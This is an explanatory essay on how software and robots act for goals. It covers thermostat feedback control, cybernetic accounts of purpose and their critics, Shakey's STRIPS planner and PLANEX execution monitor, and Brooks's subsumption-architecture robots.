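# How software acts for goals: planning, perception and control in agent architectures

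## The loop from sensing to action, shown on a thermostat

An agent architecture is a way of organising software so that it senses its surroundings, chooses actions and brings about some outcomes rather than others. Machines that fit this description can have little else in common. They include a thermostat that keeps a room warm, a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse, and a program that wraps a language model and works through a list of software bugs. People describe all of them as having purposes. They say that the thermostat is trying to get the room to 20 degrees, or that the robot wants to reach the shelf. This is often the shortest way to predict what a machine will do next, but it can also be badly wrong, because a machine that seems to pursue one outcome may pursue another, or none. It therefore matters which conditions a machine has to meet before it is true and useful to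 say that it acts for a goal.

An agent, in the minimal sense that engineers use, is a system that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back to it. The environment is everything outside the agent that can affect its observations or be affected by its actions. The agent's policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that gives an action for each observation or history of observations. An agent in this sense doesn't need a goal, so a device that reads the temperature and prints it on a paper strip is already an agent. A goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not anyone has written that outcome down inside the system. Showing that a given agent has a goal takes further argument.

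A thermostat is about the simplest machine with all of these parts. The agent is the controller on the wall, and its environment is the room, the weather and the people who open windows. The agent's observation is a temperature reading, and its action is a setting for the heater. *What is a Systems Approach? (2008)* describes a circle in which effectors (here the heater) act on the environment, sensors detect the outcome, and the sensors in turn act on the effectors. This is a closed loop, because the measured effect of earlier actions changes later ones. A toaster runs in an open loop, because it heats for two minutes without measuring how brown the bread is.

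### A heated room, step by step

Many household thermostats only switch a heater on and off. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a heater whose output varies smoothly, so suppose one of those. In each step of, say, ten minutes, the room loses 10% of the gap between its own temperature and the temperature outdoors, and the heater adds *u* degrees:

next temperature = temperature − 0.1 × (temperature − outdoor temperature) + *u*

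The householder wants 20 °C indoors. This is the setpoint, the value at which a controller is meant to hold a measured quantity. The outdoor temperature is 5 °C and later falls to −5 °C.

Suppose a heater adds 1.5 degrees to a room every step, whatever the temperature. At 20 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, the gap is 15 degrees and the room loses 1.5 degrees per step, so it stays at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the gap widens to 25 degrees, and the room loses 2.5 degrees in the next step but gains only 1.5. It cools to 19 °C after one step, 18.1 °C after two and about 17.3 °C after three. It stops cooling only at 10 °C, where the gap is 15 degrees again and the loss matches the heater's 1.5 degrees. The room has then cooled by ten degrees, as much as the air outside. The loop is open because someone set the heater's output in advance for one kind of weather, and nothing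 that happens in the room can change it.

Now suppose the controller measures the room temperature and sets the heater to 0.4 times the error, which is the setpoint minus the measured temperature. Engineers call this proportional control, and the 0.4 is its gain. With 5 °C outdoors, the room settles at 17 °C instead of the 20 °C setpoint. This is a defect of the controller, which can supply steady heat only if there is a steady error. At 20 °C the error would be zero, so the heater would add nothing while the room went on losing heat. At 17 °C the error is 3, so the heater adds 1.2, which equals what the room loses. When the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the room goes to 16, then 15.5, then 15.25, halving the remaining distance each time, and settles at 15. There the error is 5, and the heater adds 2.0, again matching the loss. The room ends up further from 20 °C than the fixed heater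 kept it in mild weather, but a ten-degree change outdoors now moves it by two degrees instead of ten.

A higher gain shrinks the leftover error. The room settles short of the setpoint by 0.1 × (20 − outdoor temperature) ÷ (gain + 0.1), so in the cold a gain of 0.9 leaves it at 17.5. No finite gain brings it to 20, and too high a gain keeps it from settling at all. Each step multiplies the room's distance from its resting temperature by 0.9 minus the gain. At a gain of 0.4 that factor is 0.5, which is the halving just described. If the unit can cool as well as heat, a gain of 1.9 makes the factor −1, and the room swings above and below its resting temperature forever. At a gain of 2, each swing is 10% larger than the last.

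Another repair is to add a constant. A heater that supplies 1.5 plus 0.4 times the error holds the room at exactly 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors, but at only 18 when it is −5 °C, because the constant again suits only one outdoor temperature. Integral control replaces the constant with 0.1 times the running total of all errors so far. While the room is below 20, the total grows and adds more heat; above 20, the total shrinks. It stops changing only when the error is zero, so the system can settle only at 20 °C. In mild weather the total settles at 15, which supplies the 1.5 degrees the room needs. After the cold arrives, the room cools to about 18.5 in three steps, then warms again and is within a third of a degree of 20 after ten. The total eventually settles at 25, which supplies the 2.5 degrees now needed.

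| Controller | Heat added each step | Room at 5 °C outdoors | Room at −5 °C outdoors | Heat supplied at −5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed heater | 1.5 | 20 °C | 10 °C | 1.5 |
| Proportional | 0.4 × error | 17 °C | 15 °C | 2.0 |
| Proportional and integral | 0.4 × error + 0.1 × accumulated error | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2.5 |

The last column matters as much as the two before it, because the heater must add different amounts of heat in different weather to keep the room's temperature steady. Cameron (1998), in *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems*, cites a theorem of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that a successful regulator needs at least as much variety in its own states as there is in the conditions it regulates against. The fixed heater has only one state, so it fails when there are two kinds of weather. A better controller would not make up for a weak heater.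 If the heater could add at most 2 degrees per step, the room would stay at 15 °C in cold weather however large the running total became.

### Steering without a plan

When a disturbance occurs, a thermostat changes its actions in the direction that counteracts the disturbance. A good clock is more regular than any thermostat, but it makes no such correction. If you push its minute hand forward by ten minutes, it will stay ten minutes fast. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* includes this resistance to disturbance in its definition of a goal, a state of affairs that a system tries to achieve and maintain "in spite of obstacles or perturbations".

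The controller does this by subtracting, multiplying and keeping a total, without planning a sequence of actions or predicting the room's future temperature. A comparator does the subtraction. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control (2007)* gives a thermostat as a purely mechanical case, in which the goal is built in and the comparator turns the difference between the goal and the present state into an error signal. The integral version also needs a memory, so its policy depends on the history of observations rather than just the latest one, but a single number holds all the history it uses.

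That number settles at 15 when it is 5 °C outdoors and at 25 when it is −5 °C. In both cases it equals the gap between the setpoint and the outdoor temperature, even though the controller has no outdoor sensor. Some theorists hold that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and this number is at least a trace of one. It is still not a world model, in the sense of information that lets a system predict the results of its actions, because the controller cannot derive a prediction from it.

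By contrast, a controller that relies on a prediction can prevent an error before it occurs. Suppose it has a thermometer outdoors and none in the room, and it sets the heater to a tenth of the gap between 20 °C and the outdoor temperature. Once the room reaches 20 °C, it stays there in both kinds of weather, although the loop is open (nothing the heater does changes the outdoor reading). But this setting assumes that the room loses 10% of the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature per step. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 20%, the predicting controller goes on supplying 2.5 degrees and the room falls to 7.5 °C. The integral controller, given a strong enough heater, brings the room back to 20 °C without any information about the window, because feedback can correct errors even when nobody foresaw their cause.

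### Purpose as negative feedback

Engineers used such loops long before anyone offered them as an account of purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, mentions domestic thermostats and the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. He traces the account of purpose to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

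Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to define purposeful behaviour. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study how an object's outputs relate to its inputs and set aside what the object is made of. They divide behaviour in stages. Active behaviour draws on the object's own energy; passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They deny that this makes all machines purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed so that its motion has no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but it does not run towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it has such a condition.

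Purposeful behaviour is then divided by whether it uses feedback. Some does not: a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any sight of the frog to correct the movement. The rest uses negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the object and its goal controls what the object does. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the old word "teleological" for this second class, which they divide further into predictive and non-predictive behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be. An amoeba following a source is non-predictive because it just goes where the source goes. The room's proportional controller is also non-predictive.

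The restriction was meant to make the word "teleology" respectable again. It had come to suggest that a future state causes the present one, which a scientist could hardly accept. In the heated room, the heater responds to the present error, the difference between the current reading and the setpoint, and the room reaches 20 °C later as an ordinary effect. The cause still comes before the effect, so even a completely deterministic machine can have a purpose in this sense.

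The definition was also scientifically useful, because it led from machines such as torpedoes to a hypothesis about the brain. A feedback machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal the other way, and overshoot again by more, so that its swings keep growing. (The room does this at a gain of 2.) According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like that, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, a condition that often follows injury to the cerebellum. A patient with purpose tremor sits still without trouble, but when they carry a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The 1943 paper therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

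### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. The 1943 paper applies the word "behaviour" to any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. As Taylor (1950) points out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, a perfectly static object then "behaves" whenever things move around it. Nahas reports two of Taylor's other examples. A roulette wheel with a weight in it reliably comes to a final condition, and a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. By the letter of the definition, both are purposeful. In their reply of the same year, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark that Taylor seems to object to nearly everything in their paper.

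The clock is the easier case. It counts only under the loose definition, which concerns final conditions. The strict definition requires behaviour to be controlled by an error, which excludes the clock because if someone moves its stopped hands to ten past three, they will still be there the next morning.

The weighted wheel does return when someone turns it, but, awkwardly, so does the room with the fixed heater. If its window is opened briefly in mild weather and the room cools to 18, it returns to 20, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, though the heater's output never changes. Taylor restates negative feedback as the case where the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing, and a cooling room fits that wording. The 1943 paper could have excluded the wheel by requiring purposeful behaviour to be active. In their reply, as Nahas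 notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener instead allowed for passive purposeful behaviour and gave the compass and the weighted roulette as examples. That is consistent, but it gives up much of the contrast that made the definition interesting.

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, whose view Cameron summarises, offers a better way to separate seeking a goal from seeking an equilibrium. When a pendulum swings back to the vertical, the displacement and the force that corrects it are not independent variables. In goal-seeking, the action and the event that provokes it are independent, and something in the system coordinates them. Heat leaks faster from a warmer room because of the physical properties of its walls, and no one can rewire that relationship. The heater's output depends on the temperature only because a controller connects the two, and a different controller could connect them differently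 or not at all. By this test, the room with the fixed heater merely has an equilibrium, while the room with the proportional controller seeks a goal. Sommerhoff also denied that goal-directed systems need explicit error signals, so a machine with no comparator could still qualify.

Applying this restriction requires looking inside the machine, or at least experimenting on it, and the real disagreement is over whether that should be necessary. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted purpose to be recognisable from behaviour alone. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a human driver. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and other critics mostly attacked this black-box approach and the choice of the word "teleological", while both camps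 took the concept of feedback for granted. That seems right. Taylor's examples count against identifying purpose by observation alone, but they are much less of a problem for someone who can also experiment by pushing the clock hands, opening the window or cutting the wire from the sensor.

Taylor had a second complaint, which none of this answers. As Cameron reports it, a machine with feedback has no purpose except the one its designer had in building it. The thermostat did not choose 20 °C, and nothing is at stake for it if the room freezes. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed the thermostat in similar terms in 1917. In Nahas's account, Perry granted that such a device makes a compensating response to its surroundings but saw no sense in saying that it responds in order to compensate. Perry thought that would require a creature that tries different actions and keeps one because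 it serves an end. Nahas goes further and argues that the purposes of artefacts always derive from those of living agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency (2026)* makes the more limited claim that feedback explains how behaviour is regulated once a target is active, but that agency involves more than this.

The complaint is fair if acting for a goal means having a purpose of one's own, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that the setpoint organises the machine's behaviour. A torpedo turns the same way when its target ship turns, no matter who chose the target. Philosophers still argue about the thermostat on this ground, and there are now formal tests as well. Daniel Dennett made the thermostat a standard example of how simple a system can be and still be described as having beliefs and desires. For analysing machines, feedback supplies a modest first condition, which is that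 actions vary with disturbances in a way that protects some outcome, whatever the origin of that outcome.

### Where the goal is

Two questions get a surprisingly long way with any such machine. Where is the goal? And what would change if it changed?

The integral controller's goal is the number on its dial, and turning the dial from 20 to 18 brings the room to 18 °C in any weather the heater can handle. The fixed heater has no stored target temperature. Its owner can cut the output from 1.5 to 1.3 and get 18 °C on a mild day, but the same setting gives 8 °C on a cold one, so the owner has changed an action, not a goal. The proportional controller has a target, but the room doesn't reach it. With the dial at 20 the room sits at 15 °C, and turning the dial to 18 brings the room to 13.4 °C. Even the integral controller controls the sensor reading rather than the room temperature. If the dial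 is at 20 and a lamp warms the sensor by three degrees, the room settles at 17 °C while the controller's error is zero.

Other machines represent their goals differently. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, worked towards a logical formula that described what its actions should make true. An operator changed the goal by supplying a different formula. Robots and software agents that run on language models take a sentence in ordinary words, which is easy to change but leaves much more to interpretation. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned from reward, a number it received after each step and was trained to accumulate. Changing the reward doesn't affect the trained program until someone trains it again, and a trained network may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training.

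Some machines have no explicit goal. The insect-like robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT in the 1980s wandered through offices and avoided collisions, though no part of them held a description of what counted as success. Unlike a thermostat, such a machine has no dial to turn, so an investigator has to move the furniture, block a sensor or disconnect a part, and see which outcomes the machine still maintains.

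## Shakey: a robot that plans first and acts afterwards

Shakey's goal was stated as a formula, which did not control the motors directly the way a thermostat's error controls its heater. Shakey's programs first used sensor data to build a model of the surroundings in logical sentences, then computed a sequence of actions that would make the goal formula true, and only then moved the robot. Roboticists call this order sense-plan-act. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports on the second, more capable version, completed in 1971.

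### The robot and its model of the rooms

Shakey was a platform about three feet long and two feet wide, with a motor-driven wheel on either side. It carried a television camera and an optical range-finder on a head that could turn and tilt, along with seven touch sensors called cat-whiskers. It had no arms, but it could push boxes with a bar. The robot carried its own batteries, but most of its computing ran on a PDP-10 computer with less than a megabyte of memory, connected by radio. The camera used so much power that it normally stayed off, and it took about ten seconds to start.

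The team kept the rooms visually simple for the camera. It used plain boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white, and chose floor tiles without visible markings. Some surfaces were black at first, but black paint reflected too little light for the range-finder.

The world model was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal language for stating relations between named things. AT(ROBOT,7,5) gives the robot's coordinates in feet, INROOM(BOX2,RCLK) places a box in the room that has a clock on the wall, and UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS) records that nothing blocks a certain doorway from one side. In *Research and Applications*, the project's final report for 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues list the 170 statements the model started with and note that earlier automatic problem solvers had worked with far smaller models.

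Two layers of action programs lay between this model and the wheels. Low-level actions rolled the robot a given distance, turned it, tilted the camera or took a picture. This level also had reflexes that stopped the robot when a whisker touched something or the bar lost contact with a box, unless a program overrode them. Intermediate-level actions did larger jobs, such as going through a doorway or pushing a box across a room. Each was a table that paired conditions with actions, usually with the condition for having finished near the top. The program read down the table to the first condition that held, ran its action, and went back to the top. If the same row came up a fourth time, the program normally stopped and returned control to whatever had called it. An intermediate-level action was therefore a closed loop, even though the planner treated it as a single step.

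### STRIPS: working back from the goal

Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced Shakey's planner, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). STRIPS describes each action with an operator, which has three parts. The preconditions must be true before the action can run. The delete list contains the statements that the action makes false, and the add list contains those it makes true. To apply an operator to a model, STRIPS removes the statements on the delete list and adds those on the add list.

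*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains the method with a small problem that needs two operators. Lower-case letters are blanks that the planner fills with particular doors, rooms and objects.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, r1, r2): go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | the robot's present room | robot in r2 |
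| PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): push object b through door d from r1 to r2 | b in r1; robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | the present rooms of the robot and b | robot in r2; b in r2 |

The robot is in room R1 and a box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 and R2, and door D2 connects R2 and R3. The goal is to get some box into R1.

STRIPS starts from the goal. It passes the goal and the model to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a logical proof, but the prover finds none. The proof could succeed if the model also contained "BOX1 in R1", so STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list can supply that statement. PUSHTHRU can supply it by pushing BOX1 into R1. The preconditions of that push become a new goal: BOX1 and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to R1. Choosing R2 as the room and D1 as the door satisfies everything except "robot in R2".

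That missing statement is the next difference to remove. GOTHRU can add it if the robot is in a room with a door to R2. The robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2, so for the first time every precondition holds. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the model, finds that the preconditions of PUSHTHRU now hold, applies it, and proves the original goal.

| Statement | At the start | After GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) | After PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1) |
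|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's room | R1 | R2 | R1 |
| BOX1's room | R2 | R2 | R1 |
| D1 connects R1 and R2 | true | true | true |
| D2 connects R2 and R3 | true | true | true |
| BOX1 is a box | true | true | true |
| Goal: some box is in R1 | false | false | true |

STRIPS reasoned backwards from the push to the walk that makes it possible, but the finished plan puts the walk first. The robot has not moved yet, so the last two columns describe hypothetical worlds, which STRIPS computed from the operators alone. In larger problems, several operators can usually add a missing statement, so STRIPS has to search a tree of alternatives.

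### What an action leaves unchanged

The description of GOTHRU doesn't mention boxes, or which doors connect which rooms. A person takes it for granted that a box stays where it is when a robot drives through a doorway, but a theorem prover can't conclude this unless some statement implies it. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary logic, the planner would need statements that GOTHRU doesn't move boxes, reconnect doors or turn boxes into something else, and similar statements for every other action. The total grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of kinds of fact, and nearly all of these statements are trivial.

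STRIPS avoids this by keeping every statement in the model unless the delete list removes it, which is why three rows of the table above never change.

The rule takes little computation, but it requires complete delete lists. If the model records that the robot is next to BOX1, the system must delete that statement when the robot drives off, along with anything derived from the robot's old position. A programmer who writes the routine for rolling forward can't foresee every such statement. In the remedy Nilsson describes, the action routines updated only a fixed set of basic statements, such as positions. Every other statement carried a list of the basic ones it depended on. When a program fetched one of these statements from the model, the system checked that the basic ones were still there and deleted the fetched statement if any were missing.

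The bookkeeping rule accounts only for changes the robot itself causes. If a person carries BOX1 out of R2 while the robot is in the doorway, the rule leaves "BOX1 in R2" in the model.

### PLANEX and the triangle table

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. Its job included execution monitoring, which means checking during a plan whether the world is as the plan requires, and repairing or replacing the plan if it isn't. For this a bare list of steps is not enough. If a step fails, the list gives no indication of which later steps depended on it. STRIPS therefore handed over each plan as a triangle table, which records what each step needs and where it comes from. For the box problem, in plain words, the table is:

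| | True from the start | Added by GOTHRU | Added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for GOTHRU | robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| Needed for PUSHTHRU | BOX1 in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | robot in R2 | |
| Needed for the goal | BOX1 is a box | | BOX1 in R1 |

To start the plan at a given step, PLANEX needs every entry in that step's row and the rows below it to be true, except the entries that the remaining steps will supply. These entries form a rectangle in the lower left of the table, and Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a kernel. The kernel for the push contains "BOX1 in R2", "D1 connects R1 and R2", "robot in R2" and "BOX1 is a box". The kernel for the goal contains only "BOX1 is a box" and "BOX1 in R1". It omits the robot's final room because the goal doesn't depend on it, so PLANEX never treats a run as a failure over where the robot ends up.

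Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in order, from the goal back to the first step. It runs the step that belongs to the first kernel it can prove from the model. If that kernel is the goal's, PLANEX stops instead. If it can't prove any kernel, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

Suppose the robot has reached R2 and is starting to push BOX1 when the box slips off the bar. The pushing routine stops and backs the robot up by two feet. If the box's position has become too uncertain, a routine one level higher can take a picture to find it again. If these local repairs don't get the box into R1, control returns to PLANEX, which needs no special instruction for this kind of accident. The goal's kernel fails, but the robot and the box are both still in R2, so the kernel for the push holds and PLANEX repeats the push. If the robot had rolled on into R1 without the box, that kernel would fail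 too, and PLANEX would go back to GOTHRU, again without a special instruction.

If instead somebody has already carried BOX1 into R1, and a picture has brought the model up to date, the goal's kernel holds at the first test and PLANEX stops without doing anything. If a different box were in R1, Shakey would still go to fetch a second one, although the goal asked only for some box. This is because the system proved the goal using BOX1 when it prepared the table, and that name stayed in the last row. Fikes and colleagues mention a more general way to fill in this cell, but say that they left it out of the program to avoid a complication.

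PLANEX can also repeat an action that cannot succeed. If someone locks D1, GOTHRU fails, but its preconditions in this small example cover only which rooms the door connects. They all still hold, so the algorithm would choose GOTHRU again, with no limit on the number of attempts. PLANEX can respond to an obstacle only if the operator descriptions include conditions that represent it in the table.

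Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, does include open doors among the preconditions, and traces how an early PLANEX should handle a longer task. The robot has to bring three boxes together. Its model misplaces the first box (which is in fact already touching the second), omits another box that stands in the way, and lists a closed door as open.

The first of the plan's six steps is to go to the first box. On the way the robot bumps into the unlisted box, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX repeats the step with a route around the obstacle. The robot arrives where the first box should be but touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects the box's position. The model now shows the first two boxes side by side, so PLANEX skips the push that would have joined them and sends the robot to the next room for the third. There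 the robot finds the door closed. No kernel holds any longer, so PLANEX calls STRIPS with each kernel as a possible goal, which allows a short detour back to any point of the old plan. STRIPS finds a route through a third room that brings the robot and the third box to the first room. PLANEX then returns to the original table and runs only its last step. Fikes anticipated this scenario and was not recording an actual run, but it shows skipping, repeating and replanning in a single task.

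### Saved plans and the two door tasks

A plan for BOX1, D1 and R2 is of little use in later problems. The 1972 version of the system therefore turned each finished plan into a general one, called a macro operator or MACROP, by replacing particular names with blanks. It then repeated the proofs of the preconditions with the blanks in them, and kept two blanks equal wherever a proof required it. Replacing every name without this check would give plans that don't work. In the box plan, the room that the robot enters must be the room that holds the box. But the room it starts from and the room it pushes the box into can differ, although both were R1 in the original problem. The general plan is to go into an adjacent room and push a box from there into any room next to that one.

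Reusing saved plans raised the frame problem again. A plan for pushing one box to one place and a second box to another leaves both boxes where the robot put them. If STRIPS later filled the blanks for both boxes with the *same* box, the saved plan would leave that box in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by adding the condition that the first box is still at its destination after the second push only if the two boxes are different.

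Raphael and colleagues describe two tasks that combine all these parts. In one, an operator types an instruction to use box 2 to block the door between the PDP-10 computer's room and the clock room, from the clock-room side. A language program turns the sentence into a logical goal, and STRIPS finds a five-step plan to achieve it. The robot is to cross a "mystery room", whose contents are marked as unknown in the model, then enter the clock room and push the box against the door.

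Once the robot is in the mystery room, the experimenters put a box in front of the door on its route. The camera detects an obstacle. A vision routine measures the object, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, along with the assumption that the robot can push it. The original route is blocked, but the general plan still works. PLANEX fills the plan's blanks with different doors and sends the robot through the computer's room instead, without calling STRIPS. The robot enters the clock room through the door that it then blocks.

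The second task is to move BOX3 away from the door. STRIPS takes the first four steps of the saved plan, which lead through two doorways into a chosen room, and uses them as a single operator. It adds one step for moving the box. PLANEX chooses a route through another room, because boxes now stand at the other two doors.

These descriptions were forecasts, and they include no planning times or success rates. Nilsson adds that the team later carried out the experiments and filmed them. The experiments are good evidence that the parts could work together, but very little evidence of how often they did. Fikes and colleagues hoped that saved plans would shorten planning and let STRIPS find longer plans than it otherwise could. Researchers still build on their method. A research blog post named after their paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that a 2026 conference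 paper combined their way of generalising plans with backward reasoning to learn policies that beat the best existing planning methods.

### Slow plans, stale models and distant sensors

Rodney Brooks, who built robots without a central plan, became the best-known critic of sense-plan-act. Critics usually complain that planning takes too long, that the robot's model of the world is out of date by the time the robot acts on it, and that sensor readings go through too much computation before they affect the wheels.

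Shakey's builders more or less conceded that planning was slow. Fikes and colleagues note that many problems of execution would disappear if the system made a new plan after every step, but they reject the idea as "too costly". Even checking a plan took a lot of computation, since each test of a kernel required a search for proofs. The triangle table was partly meant to avoid proving the same statement twice. If a statement that three kernels share turns out to be false, PLANEX can rule out all three at once. PLANEX thus gave some of the benefit of constant replanning with less computation. It does this well when the old plan, or a version with different doors and boxes, still fits the situation. Slowness did little harm in these rooms, because hardly anything moved unless the robot or an experimenter moved it. In a corridor full of people, a plan that took minutes to compute could be useless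 by the time the robot started to move.

The complaint about stale models is harder to answer. PLANEX tested its conditions against the model, not against the room, so it could react to a change only after some routine had recorded it. The team had a good solution for the robot's own position. The model included an estimate of the position error, which grew with every movement. When the estimate passed a tolerance, the robot photographed a doorway or a corner and corrected its position. The model had no such estimate for whether a doorway was still clear. The list of rooms with known contents was worse, because the vision routines relied on it. If the robot bumped into something in a "known" room, such as a box that someone had just put down, the system ruled out a new object and corrected the robot's position instead, which could make the model less accurate.

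Shakey could also misread fresh pictures. The program that checked for a clear path looked for changes in brightness along it, and at steep camera angles it mistook the texture of the supposedly featureless floor for an obstacle.

The distance between sensing and action depended on the level of control. A whisker stopped the wheels by reflex, with no logic in between, and the pushing routine checked its progress after every movement. "Plans first and acts afterwards" therefore describes STRIPS better than the whole robot, which had feedback loops inside the steps of its plans. Three-layer architectures later made this division between slow planning and fast control a design principle. But anything that mattered to the plan had to be added to the model as a sentence first, and the vision routines supplied only a few kinds of sentence. The path-checking program examined only the strip of floor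 ahead, so a box that would have served the goal perfectly could stand in full view beside the path and not be recorded in the model. The critics were right about how little of the world reached Shakey's model, but they have a weaker case against what PLANEX did with the information that got there.

### Changing the goal

If someone changes the goal in the box problem to "BOX1 in R3", the unchanged program uses the same two operators and initial facts to produce a different plan, in which Shakey goes through D1 as before and then pushes the box through D2. While a thermostat's user can only choose another temperature, Shakey's users could write a goal formula for any arrangement that the model's vocabulary could describe and the operators could bring about.

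But STRIPS tested the formula only against the model, so Shakey could fail like the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. If the goal is for BOX1 to be in R1, and the model still lists it there after a visitor has moved it to R3, STRIPS proves the goal from the initial facts. The plan then has no steps, and the robot stays where it is.

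## Brooks's robots: behaviour without a central plan

Rodney Brooks tried to avoid the problem of stale models by building robots without a central model. A sense-plan-act robot can do nothing until its builders have finished every stage. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divides the control system into layers, according to what the robot should be able to do. The first layer connects sensors to motors and keeps the robot from touching anything. Once it works, the builder leaves it unchanged and adds a layer that makes the robot wander, then one that sends it towards distant places. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. He planned further layers, up to ones that would reason about objects and plan changes to the world. The robot he had built, later named Allen, had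 two layers and most of a third.

Each layer is a network of small modules. Each module is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a time limit runs out. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and communicate only by sending messages along wires. Each input keeps only the latest message, so messages are quite often lost.

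A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can suppress an input, substituting its own message and blocking the usual ones for a fixed time, or it can inhibit an output, so that any messages the lower module sends there during a fixed time are lost. The lower layer keeps running in both cases. If the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's messages soon get through again, and the robot falls back on simpler behaviour without any program diagnosing a fault.

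### Allen meets an obstacle

Allen was about 17 inches across and carried two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine, as Shakey's did, but it moved around a cluttered laboratory that nobody had simplified for it.

In the bottom layer, a module called Sonar turns the readings into a map of obstacles centred on the robot. Collide stops the wheels if something is directly ahead. Feelforce treats each detected point as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends the motors a command to move away. With this layer alone, Allen finds an empty space and stays there until something approaches, and two people can herd it through a doorway.

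The middle layer adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which treats that heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes. Avoid's result suppresses Runaway's command. In the top layer, when the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander and starts a search for a corridor of free space. (Brooks meant to find corridors with the cameras, but used sonar while the vision program was unfinished.) Pathplan receives the chosen corridor as an angle and a distance, and sends headings to Avoid in place of Wander's until the wheel counts show that the robot has arrived.

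Suppose Pathplan is steering Allen straight ahead with a pull of 1, and an obstacle pushes the robot away with a force of 1 divided by the square of the distance in metres. A box lies 45 degrees to the left of Allen's heading. At two metres the box's push is 0.25, and Avoid turns the heading 12 degrees to the right. If the box were still at 45 degrees at one metre, the push would be 1 and the turn about 67 degrees. Pathplan monitors the total of the robot's reported movements, which a separate module, Integrate, adds up. As Allen passes the box, the push fades and Pathplan steers it back towards the goal. No module has planned a route around the box. If a person steps directly in front of the robot, Collide stops it whatever the upper layers are sending.

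By the same arithmetic, a wall can stop Allen short of its goal. If a sonar error puts the goal behind a wall, the robot drives forward until the wall's push cancels the goal's pull, which in this example happens at one metre. Avoid ignores movements that would take less than a second, so it sends no command and the robot stands still. A few seconds later Whenlook starts a search for another corridor, which gets Allen moving again but makes it give up its goal. Whenlook receives only a busy-or-idle signal, so it can't distinguish a stuck robot from one that has arrived.

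### Herbert and the drink cans

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, was built to take drink cans from people's offices. Jonathan Connell's 1989 report on it, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 behaviours running on 24 loosely connected processors. Brooks explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) how they produced a sequence of actions although none of them contained the sequence:

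| What the sensors register | What Herbert does | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| The laser rangefinder picks out a can-like shape | Drives until its arm is lined up with the can | The wheels stop |
| The wheels are not turning | Starts searching with the arm | The hand comes close to the can |
| Sensors on the hand detect the can | Moves the fingers to either side of it | The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers |
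| Something has broken the beam | Closes the hand | The hand holds the can |
| The hand is holding something | Pulls the arm back | Herbert can carry the can home, using a compass and proximity sensors |

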